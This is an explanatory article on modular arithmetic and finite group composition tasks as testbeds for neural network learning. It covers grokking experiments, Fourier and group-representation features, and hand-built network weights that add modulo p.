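# Modular arithmetic and finite group tasks as testbeds for neural network learning

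## What are modular arithmetic and finite group tasks?

Modular arithmetic and finite group tasks are small, exactly defined problems on which researchers train neural networks to study how networks learn. The best known is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when x + y is divided by p. Group composition generalizes this task. Its inputs are two elements of a finite group, such as two rearrangements of five objects, and its answer is the element that results from combining them. All the questions and answers of such a task fit into one finite table, so a researcher can withhold part of the table during training and then test the network on every withheld entry. This is why *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) calls modular arithmetic a useful, controlled setting.

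### Arithmetic modulo p

Arithmetic modulo p works like a clock face with p hours. Counting past p − 1 leads back to 0, so modulo 5 the sum 3 + 4 is 2. Mathematicians write $\mathbb{Z}_p$ for the numbers 0 to p − 1 with this addition. The complete table for $\mathbb{Z}_5$ has 25 entries:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
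| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

There are $p^2$ ordered pairs (x, y). *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) uses p = 97, which gives 9,409 pairs. Papers often use a prime p, though Gromov's set-up does not require one.

Multiplication modulo p also gives a table, and it is closely related to addition. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run through 2, 4, 3, 1 and then repeat, so multiplying two nonzero numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 4.

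A network takes lists of numbers as input. The usual way to turn x into a list is one-hot encoding, which uses p entries, all zero except for a 1 in the position for x. For p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Joining the lists for x and y end to end gives an input of length 2p. This encoding carries no information about size or order. The lists for 3 and 4 are as far apart as the lists for 3 and 0, so if a trained network represents the numbers as points on a clock face, it must have learned that arrangement from the entries of the table.

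The training fraction is the share of the $p^2$ pairs used for training, and the remaining pairs form the test set. At p = 97, a training fraction of one half puts about 4,700 pairs in each set. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a small example of what the split can reveal. Suppose the training set modulo 5 consists of 1 + 2 → 3, 1 + 4 → 0 and 3 + 4 → 2. A lookup table with these three entries fits the data perfectly but has no entry for 2 + 4. The rule of addition modulo 5 fits the data equally well and gives 1 for 2 + 4. The two solutions therefore have the same training accuracy but different test accuracy.

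A network can learn to predict the rest of a table from one part only if the entries follow a rule. Gromov counts $p^{p^2}$ ways to fill a p × p table with numbers from 0 to p − 1. In the overwhelming majority of them, the entries are effectively random, so training on one part would not help with the rest.

Some experiments have no test set. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, train mostly on the complete table because this makes training steadier and the weights easier to interpret. Such experiments can show which solution a network reaches, but not whether it would have reached that solution from part of the table.

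### The network and its training

Much of the theory concerns one small network, which computes

$$\text{output} = V \cdot \sigma(W \cdot \text{input}).$$

The matrix W has one row for each neuron in the hidden layer, and the number of neurons is the width. Since the input contains only two 1s, multiplying by W picks out two weights per neuron, one for x and one for y, and adds them. The function σ is then applied to each neuron's sum separately, and is either the square, $\sigma(z) = z^2$, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. V forms p weighted sums of the results, one score for each possible answer, and the prediction is the answer with the highest score. Most authors call this a two-layer network, after its two weight matrices, but *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) calls it a one-hidden-layer network. The network has 3p weights per neuron, so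 with p = 97 and a width of 500 it has 145,500 weights, many times the number of entries in the table.

The function σ is necessary because without it every score would be a number that depends on x plus a number that depends on y. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that no linear map can turn the encodings of group elements into the encoding of their product when the encodings have mean zero. Squaring avoids this problem because $(u + v)^2 = u^2 + 2uv + v^2$, and the middle term depends on both inputs together.

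Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in a direction that reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual loss is cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the p scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. It is about 4.6 per pair for a network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers, and falls to near zero as the network becomes confident and correct. Gromov uses the mean squared error instead, as do Marchetti and colleagues. This is the average squared distance between the output and the encoded answer. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fraction of itself at each step.

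Many experiments use a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of symbols, such as "x + y =", and assigns a vector to each position. In its attention layers, each position receives a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small two-layer network then processes each position separately. For modular addition, researchers read the answer from the final position.

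A neural network can train in two quite different ways. In the kernel regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values, and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that as the width goes to infinity under standard scaling, gradient descent becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from fixed similarities between inputs. In feature learning, the hidden layer adapts to the task. Which of the two occurs depends on the width, the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), a tutorial, explains that small updates keep the network in the kernel regime, while large ones let it learn features.

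Grokking occurs when a network reaches good test accuracy long after it has fitted its training data. Zhao defines it using two times: $t_{\text{train}}$, when training accuracy becomes nearly perfect, and $t_{\text{test}}$, when test accuracy does. A run groks if $t_{\text{test}}$ is much larger than $t_{\text{train}}$, and the ratio of the two measures the delay. The ratio depends on the threshold for "nearly perfect" (raising it from 95 to 99 percent can change the ratio), so delays reported in different papers are not strictly comparable.

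### Finite groups

Addition modulo p is an example of a group operation. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set and satisfies three rules. The first is that bracketing doesn't matter, so (ab)c = a(bc). The second is that the set has an identity, an element that leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. The third is that every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. In $\mathbb{Z}_5$, the identity is 0 and the inverse of 3 is 2. The table of all products is called the group's Cayley table, and the 5 × 5 table above is the Cayley table of $\mathbb{Z}_5$. Because every element has an inverse, each element appears exactly once in every row and every column. $\mathbb{Z}_p$ is a cyclic group, which means that combining a single element (here 1) with itself repeatedly produces all the others.

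A group is commutative, or Abelian, if ab = ba for every pair. Permutations usually do not commute. The symmetric group $S_n$ consists of all the ways to rearrange n objects, and its operation is to do one rearrangement after another. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) gives an example in $S_5$. Let f send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 2, 5, 1, 4, 3, and let g send them to 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. Applying f and then g swaps 2 and 4 (for instance, f sends 2 to 5, and g sends 5 to 4). Applying g and then f swaps 4 and 5. A network that learns this group must therefore treat its left and right inputs differently.

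$S_3$ has 6 elements and $S_5$ has 120, so the Cayley table of $S_5$ has 14,400 entries. The order of multiplication matters for half of the pairs in $S_3$ and, according to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), for 94 percent of those in $S_5$. The alternating group $A_5$, which is also non-commutative, contains the 60 even permutations of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce.

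A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. For example, the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave 5 in place form a subgroup. Applying a fixed permutation that sends 5 to 2 after each of these gives all 24 permutations that send 5 to 2. This shifted copy of the subgroup is called a coset. There are five such cosets, one for each destination of 5, and they divide the 120 permutations into equal, non-overlapping parts. Applying the fixed permutation first also gives five cosets, but the permutations in each one agree on which object ends up at 5. In a commutative group, both orders give the same cosets. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, so when p is prime, the only subgroups of $\mathbb{Z}_p$ are {0} and $\mathbb{Z}_p$ itself, and the only cosets are single elements and the whole group.

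### Z₅ as rotations and waves

Addition modulo 5 is equivalent to adding angles and ignoring full turns. If the numbers 0 to 4 are spaced evenly around a circle, each number x corresponds to a rotation by 72x degrees. Adding 3 and 4 then means adding rotations of 216 and 288 degrees. The total is 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the rotation for 2.

Larger steps work just as well. If x stands for a rotation by 144x degrees, then 3 gives 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, and 4 gives 576, or 216. The total is 288 degrees, which is again the rotation for 2. In general there is one such scheme for each frequency k from 0 to p − 1. Complex numbers express it compactly, because multiplying two numbers on the unit circle adds their angles:

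$$\rho_k(x) = e^{2\pi i k x / p}, \qquad \rho_k(x + y) = \rho_k(x)\,\rho_k(y).$$

These functions are the characters of $\mathbb{Z}_p$. They are also waves. As x runs from 0 to p − 1, the point $\rho_k(x)$ goes round the circle k times, and its horizontal coordinate traces $\cos(2\pi k x/p)$, a wave with k cycles. The discrete Fourier transform writes any function f on $\mathbb{Z}_p$, which is just a list of p numbers, as a sum of these waves. The strength of wave k is

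$$\hat f(k) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{x=0}^{p-1} f(x)\, e^{-2\pi i k x / p}.$$

The list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has five coefficients, all equal to 1/5, and its waves add up to 1 at position 0 and cancel everywhere else. For a list of real numbers, the frequencies k and p − k describe the same wave, so an odd p has (p − 1)/2 distinct waves besides the constant one. There are 2 such waves for p = 5 and 11 for p = 23, the modulus He and colleagues use in their main experiments on modular addition.

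### S₃ as matrices

Rotations of a circle cannot represent $S_3$ fully. Real and complex numbers commute under multiplication, so any map that assigns a single number to each permutation and preserves products must give ab and ba the same number, even when they are different permutations. Matrices need not commute, so they can represent $S_3$ fully. A representation ρ assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It is irreducible, or an irrep, if no single change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks.

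$S_3$ has three irreps. The trivial one assigns 1 to everything. The sign assigns +1 to the even permutations and −1 to the odd ones. The third uses 2 × 2 matrices, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, write out in full. Let ω be the complex number for a rotation by 120 degrees and $\bar\omega$ the one for the opposite rotation. Write (1 2) for the permutation that swaps 1 and 2, and (1 2 3) for the cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Swapping first and cycling second corresponds to the product

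$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \omega & 0 \\ 0 & \bar\omega \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \bar\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the matrix on the right is the one for (1 3). Tracing the objects by hand gives the same answer: 1 goes to 2 and then 3, 2 goes to 1 and back to 2, and 3 stays put and then goes to 1. In the opposite order ω and $\bar\omega$ trade places in the result, which is then the matrix for (2 3).

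In every finite group, the squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the size of the group. The three irreps of $S_3$ have dimensions 1, 1 and 2, and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Multiplying all six elements of $S_3$ by a fixed element reorders them, and a 6 × 6 matrix can represent the reordering. A suitable change of coordinates breaks these matrices into irreps, each appearing as many times as its dimension, so the trivial and sign irreps appear once each and the two-dimensional irrep appears twice. In a commutative group every irrep has dimension 1, so $\mathbb{Z}_p$ has p irreps, which are its p waves.

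For any group, the character of a representation assigns each element the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The character of the two-dimensional irrep of $S_3$ is 2 for the identity, −1 for the two 3-cycles and 0 for the three swaps. In a one-dimensional representation, each matrix is a single number and equals its own trace, so the waves on $\mathbb{Z}_p$ are both irreps and characters.

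### The group Fourier transform

The Fourier transform carries over to any finite group G once irreps take the place of waves. For a function f that assigns a number to each group element, and for each irrep ρ, multiply the matrix of every element's inverse by the value of f at that element, and average over the group:

$$\hat f[\rho] = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} f(g)\, \rho(g^{-1}).$$

Here |G| is the number of elements in G. The transform gives one matrix for each irrep, and together these matrices determine f. On $S_3$, it turns the six values of f into one number for the trivial irrep, one for the sign irrep, and a 2 × 2 matrix for the two-dimensional irrep. On $\mathbb{Z}_p$, the formula is the discrete Fourier transform. Marchetti and colleagues leave out the division by |G|, which only rescales the coefficients.

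With one-hot inputs, each neuron has one weight for every possible left input and one for every possible right input, so each set of weights is a function on the group. Researchers can therefore apply this transform to a trained neuron's weights and measure how much of each irrep they contain. On $\mathbb{Z}_p$, a neuron whose weights consist of a single wave is a Fourier feature. On $A_5$, whose irreps have dimensions 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the transform splits the 60 weights for either input into one block per irrep, with 1, 9, 9, 16 and 25 coefficients.

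## Why did they become standard laboratory tasks?

Neural networks learned modular arithmetic more than twenty years before it became a common research tool. The early experiments already withheld some table entries from training, used symbols with no built-in order, and produced solutions that a person could check, but few researchers took up the tasks. More did after 2021, when a group at OpenAI reported networks that memorized part of a table and predicted the rest correctly much later in training.

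### Early experiments

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, used modular arithmetic to test a method for learning relations between things. The method represents each thing as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the vector for a person by the matrix for "aunt", for example, should give a vector close to the one for that person's aunt. In the arithmetic task, the things were the numbers 0 to 9 and the relations were nine operations, from −4 to +4, all modulo 10, which makes 90 facts, such as 9 + 3 → 2. After training on 70 of them, chosen at random, the system answered all 90 correctly.

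Two-entry vectors were enough, so the solution can be drawn on paper. The ten numbers lie at the corners of a regular polygon, and each operation rotates it. Paccanaro and Hinton wrote one solution by hand, in which +1 is a rotation by 36 degrees. In the trained solution, +1 is a rotation by −108 degrees, +2 by 144 and +3 by 36. The scheme is the same but with frequency 7 instead of 1, since −108 degrees is the same rotation as 7 × 36. Larger moduli were harder. Given 350 of the 450 facts modulo 50, the system usually made a few errors, and one run got 446 right.

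The method's design largely led to this solution, since every operation had to be a matrix and rotations are among the simplest matrices. The system also treated the number 3 and the operation +3 as unrelated. *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships* (Sutskever and Hinton, 2008) removed this limitation by representing both numbers and operations as 4 × 4 matrices. Sutskever and Hinton trained the system on addition and multiplication modulo 12, which together give 288 facts, and ran each test five times. The system made no test errors with 30 facts withheld, an average of 6.8 with 60 withheld, and 24 with 90 withheld. It answered every training fact correctly in all three cases. The paper thus documented a gap between perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy that widened as the training fraction fell. Its results could not show a delay like grokking, because they count errors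 only at the end of training.

In *Learning Algebraic Structures*, He and Kim (2019) trained a classifier to judge whether a whole table was the Cayley table of a group or a random Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. For tables of size 8, they mixed 15,000 Latin squares with 8,000 shuffled Cayley tables and trained on 5,000 of them. On the rest, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the correct answers, where 0 means guessing. Much of this success may come from familiarity, since the test tables were reshufflings of the same five groups. When He and Kim trained on three of the groups, the classifier recognized about three quarters of the tables from the other two. It did no better than chance (49 percent correct) at telling whether two tables represented the same group with its elements relabeled. Such a classifier never has to compute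 a product, so it is of little help in studying how a network combines two elements.

### The OpenAI experiments

According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI wanted to know how many sums a language model needs before it can add any two numbers. Their models memorized the sums in the training set and failed on new ones. Burda and Edwards then accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) also describes the long training as an accident.

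Power, Burda and colleagues first presented *Grokking* at a workshop on mathematical reasoning in 2021, and most later papers cite the 2022 version. Researchers had long used algorithmic tasks such as copying, sorting and multi-digit addition, but mostly with unlimited training data, and they often tested on longer sequences than those in training. Power and colleagues instead trained on part of a small, fixed table and measured accuracy on the rest, much like filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

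Each example was an equation of five symbols, "x ∘ y = z", where ∘ stands for the operation. The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Most of the operations were modulo 97, including addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials, such as $x^2 + y^2$ and $x^3 + xy$. (Division modulo a prime undoes multiplication. Modulo 5, 3/2 is 4, because 2 × 4 leaves remainder 3.) One operation divided x by y when y was odd and subtracted y from x when y was even. Other operations used the group $S_5$.

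Power and colleagues' best-known result is for division modulo 97, with half of the examples used for training. Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect, so the ratio of $t_{\text{test}}$ to $t_{\text{train}}$ was about a thousand. They deliberately made this case extreme, turning off weight decay and allowing ten times their usual number of steps to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that worked. With more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together.

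The amount of data had a large effect on training time. For multiplication in $S_5$, with between 25 and 30 percent of the table in the training set, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to 99 percent test accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent makes training five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. Within a certain range, less data increased the computation needed but final accuracy stayed at 100 percent, whereas in ordinary machine learning less data usually lowers final accuracy.

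The transformer failed to generalize on some rules within 100,000 training steps. With $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it memorized its training set but learned nothing about the other entries, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. A longer run might have succeeded, as it did for division. However, Gromov later found that a network without attention also fails to generalize on this polynomial, at training fractions above 0.9, and he knew of no way to predict which rules a given architecture will learn. A rule does not need a tidy algebraic structure for the transformer to generalize, since it did so on the rule that mixes division and subtraction.

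### What made the tasks useful

Google PAIR, a research group at Google, calls modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". Biologists chose the fruit fly largely for convenience, and the most basic convenience of modular addition is that researchers can list every possible input. They can therefore study which examples matter, as well as how many. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, did this with addition modulo 97. They split the addition table in half at random and observed grokking. They then repeated the split but kept each pair (a, b) in the same half as its mirror image (b, a). With the same network and training settings, test accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different splits and random seeds.

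Counting the pairs in each training set helps explain the result. If order is ignored, a random half of the table covers about three quarters of all pairs, because a pair is covered when either order is included. A split that keeps both orders of each pair on the same side covers only half, so its training set contains less information about addition despite being the same size. Grokking gradually returned when Tian and colleagues relaxed this constraint until about 70 percent of the pairs had both orders on the same side. With photographs or text, researchers could not determine so precisely which test examples follow from which training examples.

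Test error is also exact, because the network is tested on every withheld example rather than a sample. If researchers withhold half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97, one wrong answer lowers test accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. They can therefore check whether a network has learned a rule completely or almost completely, and at what training step it did so.

The labels contain no mistakes unless someone puts them there, so an experimenter who adds wrong answers knows which ones a network could only have memorized. Power and colleagues replaced some of the training answers with answers taken from other equations. The network still reached 100 percent training accuracy every time, so it had memorized the wrong answers. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on test performance, but 2,000 or 3,000 seriously harmed it. A network can evidently hold both memorized exceptions and a general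 rule. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) also uses deliberately corrupted algorithmic datasets to separate generalization from memorization.

Because these tasks have exact solutions, researchers can also compare the weights a network learns with weights written by hand. Gromov gave explicit weights for a two-layer network that adds modulo p and found that gradient descent produces similar ones. For most practical tasks, such as recognizing a face, nobody can write down weights to compare with. The possibility of comparison is one reason the tasks attracted researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Marchetti and colleagues count modular addition among the most influential case studies in that field.

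Researchers can adjust a task's difficulty by changing, for example, the modulus, the training fraction, the network's width or the rule. Changing only the rule lets them study what makes one rule harder to learn than another. In the OpenAI experiments, symmetric rules, which give the same answer when x and y are swapped, tended to need less data than similar asymmetric ones. Addition, for instance, needed less than subtraction. Power and colleagues thought the transformer might be partly responsible, since it can learn a symmetric rule by ignoring the order of its inputs. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, as expected, because dividing nonzero numbers amounts to subtracting exponents, and a network that receives arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two operations.

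Finally, the experiments take so little compute that a single graphics processor can reproduce them quickly, and OpenAI has published the code. Researchers can therefore study questions that need many runs. Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 networks for one comparison of width, group size and sequence length. Power and colleagues trained networks on $S_5$ from different random starting weights and stopped when about half had high test accuracy. The successful networks tended to lie in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, and the correlation between sharpness and test accuracy was −0.80. This does not show that flatness causes generalization, but measuring even a correlation of this kind in large models would take a lot of compute.

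### What group composition leaves out

Group composition is convenient to study, and Marchetti and colleagues argue that it is also central to many practical problems. Each move of a Rubik's Cube is an element of a finite group, and a sequence of moves is their product. A robot that tracks its position has to combine successive displacements and turns, which are rigid motions and form an infinite group. In both cases order usually matters, as it does in $S_5$.

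The argument holds for only one part of these problems. Working out where a sequence of moves leaves the cube is group composition, but solving the cube requires searching for a sequence that leads to a given position. A robot must also estimate its motions from imperfect sensors before it can combine them. Groups cannot describe some simpler processes at all. Every group element has an inverse, so every step can be undone, but a reset button sends all states to the same one, and the earlier state cannot be recovered. Marchetti and colleagues name such irreversible operations and the nested rules of formal grammars as natural extensions of their work.

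The closed table also limits what "generalization" can mean. Each test question uses the same p symbols as the training set, so a network never has to deal with a new number. Ordinary addition has no such limit. When Paccanaro and Hinton trained their system on the numbers 1 to 50 without a modulus, it arranged them along a spiral. The sums 49 + 3, 48 + 4 and 50 + 2 all landed at almost the same point on the continuation of the spiral, where 52 would belong, although 52 was not in the data. Arithmetic modulo 97 doesn't allow this test because it has no numbers outside the table.

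Every pair of inputs occurs exactly once in the full table, and in addition modulo p every answer occurs exactly p times. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare, and a language model has to handle both. Because the table has no such imbalance, an experiment on how networks learn rare cases must add it deliberately.

Finally, the symbols in a modular table have no prior meaning, so a network must learn a useful representation of them from scratch. Most real inputs already carry useful structure. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to have similar colours, and a network can use that before it knows anything about the objects in the picture. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the dramatic form of grokking on algorithmic data to the need to learn representations. It also reports producing delayed generalization with images, language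 and molecules, and eliminating it on algorithmic data, so the delay is neither unique to these tasks nor inevitable in them.

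## How can a two-layer network add modulo p exactly?

A two-layer network can add modulo p by treating numbers as angles. Its input weights turn x and y into waves, and squaring the sum of these waves produces their product. This product contains a wave that depends only on x + y, and the output weights make that wave peak at the correct answer. Gromov gave explicit weights that do this, which can be checked with school trigonometry.

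### Weights made of waves

Each hidden neuron has a frequency k and two phases, α and β, which shift its waves along the number line. Write θ = 2πk/p for the angle of one step at that frequency. The neuron's weights are then

$$\text{for } x:\ \cos(\theta x + \alpha), \qquad \text{for } y:\ \cos(\theta y + \beta), \qquad \text{to answer } j:\ \cos(\theta j + \alpha + \beta).$$

Gromov draws α and β at random for every neuron and uses all frequencies equally. The output phase must be the sum of the two input phases.

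Let A = θx + α and B = θy + β. With one-hot inputs, the neuron receives cos A + cos B, and squaring gives

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12 \cos 2A + \tfrac12 \cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

The last two terms come from the cross term 2 cos A cos B, through the identity cos P cos Q = ½ cos(P − Q) + ½ cos(P + Q). The output weight then multiplies everything by cos C, where C = θj + α + β. Applying the same identity again gives nine waves, which *To grok or not to grok* writes out in full. Each has the form height × cos(θ × combination + leftover phase):

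| Combination | Height | Leftover phase |
|---|---|---|
| x + y − j | 1/2 | none |
| x + y + j | 1/2 | 2α + 2β |
| x − y − j | 1/2 | −2β |
| x − y + j | 1/2 | 2α |
| 2x − j | 1/4 | α − β |
| 2x + j | 1/4 | 3α + β |
| 2y − j | 1/4 | β − α |
| 2y + j | 1/4 | α + 3β |
| j | 1 | α + β |

Only the wave in x + y − j has no leftover phase. When j is the correct answer, x + y − j is a multiple of p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1 at every frequency. Each neuron adds ½ to the correct score, so N neurons add N/2. At any other j, the angles for the different frequencies are spread evenly around the circle, and their cosines cancel.

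The other eight waves have random phases, so they partly cancel when the network adds up its N neurons. From the heights in the table, the typical noise in a score is about √N. With 100 neurons the noise is about 10 against a signal of 50, and with 10,000 it is about 100 against 5,000. At p = 97, the correct answer must score higher than 96 others on each of 9,409 pairs, which makes about 900,000 comparisons. If the noise roughly follows a bell curve, a few hundred neurons should be enough to get them all right. Gromov points out that the extra neurons add no new frequencies but repeat the existing ones with other phases, which improves the cancellation.

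Carefully chosen phases can make the cancellation exact. One construction uses six neurons of the same frequency, with α set to 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees and β = 4α. In every row of the table except the first, the six leftover phases are spread evenly around the circle, so the six waves sum to zero. Doing this for all 48 nonzero frequencies at p = 97 takes 288 neurons. The correct answer then gets a score of 144 and every wrong answer gets −1.5.

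Gromov found by experiment that the same weights also solve the task when ReLU replaces the square, though they need more width, and he has no proof of this. A cube would fail because it is an odd function. Adding half a turn to both α and β reverses the sign of the neuron's sum but leaves its output weights unchanged, so with an odd activation, neurons whose phases differ in this way cancel completely.

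### When both inputs share their weights

He et al. study a network that uses the same input weights for x and y, so α = β in every neuron. This removes the leftover phase from two more rows of the table, 2x − j and 2y − j. Those waves now add up just as the correct one does, so they remain however wide the network is.

The resulting scores have an exact formula at finite width. It requires N neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 nonzero frequencies, where p is odd. The quantity a, the square of a neuron's input amplitude times its output amplitude, must be the same for all neurons. Within each frequency, the phases must be balanced so that waves with leftover phase 2α or 4α cancel. Adding up the three remaining waves then needs only one fact about cosines:

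$$\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} \cos\frac{2\pi k s}{p} = \begin{cases} (p-1)/2 & \text{if } s \text{ is a multiple of } p, \\ -1/2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Weighting the three waves by their heights, ½, ¼ and ¼, gives

$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{aN}{2}\left(-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[\,j = x+y\,] + \frac{p}{4}\,[\,j = 2x\,] + \frac{p}{4}\,[\,j = 2y\,]\right),$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 if it does not. He and colleagues call this a flawed indicator function. A perfect indicator would single out x + y, but this one also has smaller peaks at 2x and 2y.

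For p = 23, x = 3 and y = 5, the scores in units of aN/2 are:

| Answer j | Score |
|---|---|
| 8 (correct, x + y) | 10.5 |
| 6 (2x) | 4.75 |
| 10 (2y) | 4.75 |
| each of the other 20 | −1 |

When x = y, the two false peaks fall on the correct answer, which then scores −1 + 11.5 + 5.75 + 5.75 = 22. Every other answer scores −1. Doubling a number is therefore the easiest case, because the correct answer leads by 23 instead of 5.75.

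The false peaks matter little under cross-entropy. The correct answer's score exceeds theirs by aNp/8, so larger weights widen the gap, and softmax turns a large enough gap into a probability as close to 1 as desired. The false peaks matter more under mean squared error, where the target score at 2x and 2y is 0. Larger weights raise the false peaks along with the true one, so this network cannot match those targets exactly.

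Another weakness of shared weights is that the strength of a neuron's signal depends on x − y, because cos A + cos B equals 2 cos((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2). If x − y is close to half a period of the neuron's wave, the two inputs nearly cancel and the neuron contributes almost nothing. Neurons of other frequencies make up for this when p is odd. When p is even and y = x + p/2, the inputs cancel completely at every odd frequency, and the even frequencies give j and j + p/2 the same output weight, so the correct answer ties with a wrong one. Gromov's separate phases avoid this problem.

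### Other rules with the same kind of solution

Because the inputs are one-hot, a neuron's input weights are a list with one entry per number. Replacing cos(θx + α) with cos(θx² + α) changes the entries but not the rest of the argument, so the same construction works for any rule of the form f(x) + g(y) modulo p, including x² + y².

It also extends to functions of the sum. If the answer is F(x + y) and F never gives two sums the same answer, the output weights only have to be relabeled. Gromov's formula relabels them by working backwards from each answer to the sum that produced it. For $(x + y)^2$, two sums, s and −s, usually give the same answer, and a formula that uses only one of them is right about half the time. Giving each answer the output weights of all the sums that produce it, added together, fixes this and works for every function F. Gromov's trained network for $(x + y)^2$ shows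 the pattern of both square roots, while his formula shows only one.

Gromov had no formula for multiplication. Doshi and colleagues gave one in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), using discrete logarithms, the exponents that turn multiplication modulo a prime p into addition modulo p − 1. The weights are the same as for addition, except that they are ordered by exponent and their waves repeat every p − 1 steps. Zero has no exponent, so it has its own neuron, which activates only when an input is 0 and contributes only to the output for 0.

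The construction also works for sums of $S$ numbers. Each number gets its own phase, the activation raises the neuron's sum to the power $S$, and the output phase is the sum of all $S$ input phases. Expanding the power gives a single wave of height $S!/2^S$ that has no leftover phase, and many unwanted waves that have one. The number of unwanted waves grows exponentially with $S$, and so does the width needed to suppress them.

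Many polynomials do not seem to have a solution of this kind. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that training will produce perfect test accuracy on rules of the form

$$h\big(g_1(x) + g_2(y)\big) \bmod p$$

and generally fail on others. This form includes multiplication, with logarithms as $g_1$ and $g_2$ and exponentiation as h. They trained networks of width 5,000 on half of each table, in pairs of rules that differed by one extra term. For example, $(4x + y^2)^3$ modulo 97 reached 100 percent test accuracy, but $(4x + y^2)^3 + xy$ reached only 2.3 percent. The polynomial $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, on which the OpenAI transformer failed, also falls outside the form.

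The results are less clear-cut for some rules. With y subtracted from $(5x^3 + 2y^4)^2$, test accuracy was still 72 percent modulo 97, but only 2.6 percent modulo 23. Gromov's network reached about 97 percent on $x^2 + xy + y^2$, with a large gap between training and test loss. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the experiments can show only that training did not find a general solution.

Weights that reproduce these tables exist. Since $(u + v)^2 - (u - v)^2 = 4uv$, a pair of neurons with squared activations can respond to a single table entry, and $2p^2$ neurons can store any table, though such a network is only a lookup table.

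Doshi and colleagues show that a deeper network can compute the difficult polynomials by combining small networks with hand-written weights. For a term such as $2x^4y$, one network computes $x^4y$, without the coefficient. A sharp softmax turns each result into a nearly one-hot vector, and a final network applies the coefficients and adds the terms. The combined network was 100 percent accurate on all three of the three-term polynomials they tried, each modulo 23 and modulo 97. It used 500 neurons for each multiplication and 2,000 for the addition.

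### How many neurons does addition need?

Three squared neurons are enough to add two numbers modulo any odd p, if the only requirement is that the correct answer gets the highest score. Give them the same frequency, shared input weights, and phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. All the waves with leftover phases cancel, and the score becomes

$$3 \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\theta(x-y)}{2}\right) \cos\big(\theta(x+y-j)\big).$$

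For odd p and k = 1, the squared factor is never zero, so the correct answer always has the highest score. The margin can be tiny, though. With p = 97 and inputs 48 and 0, the correct answer scores less than 0.000002 above the next-highest answers.

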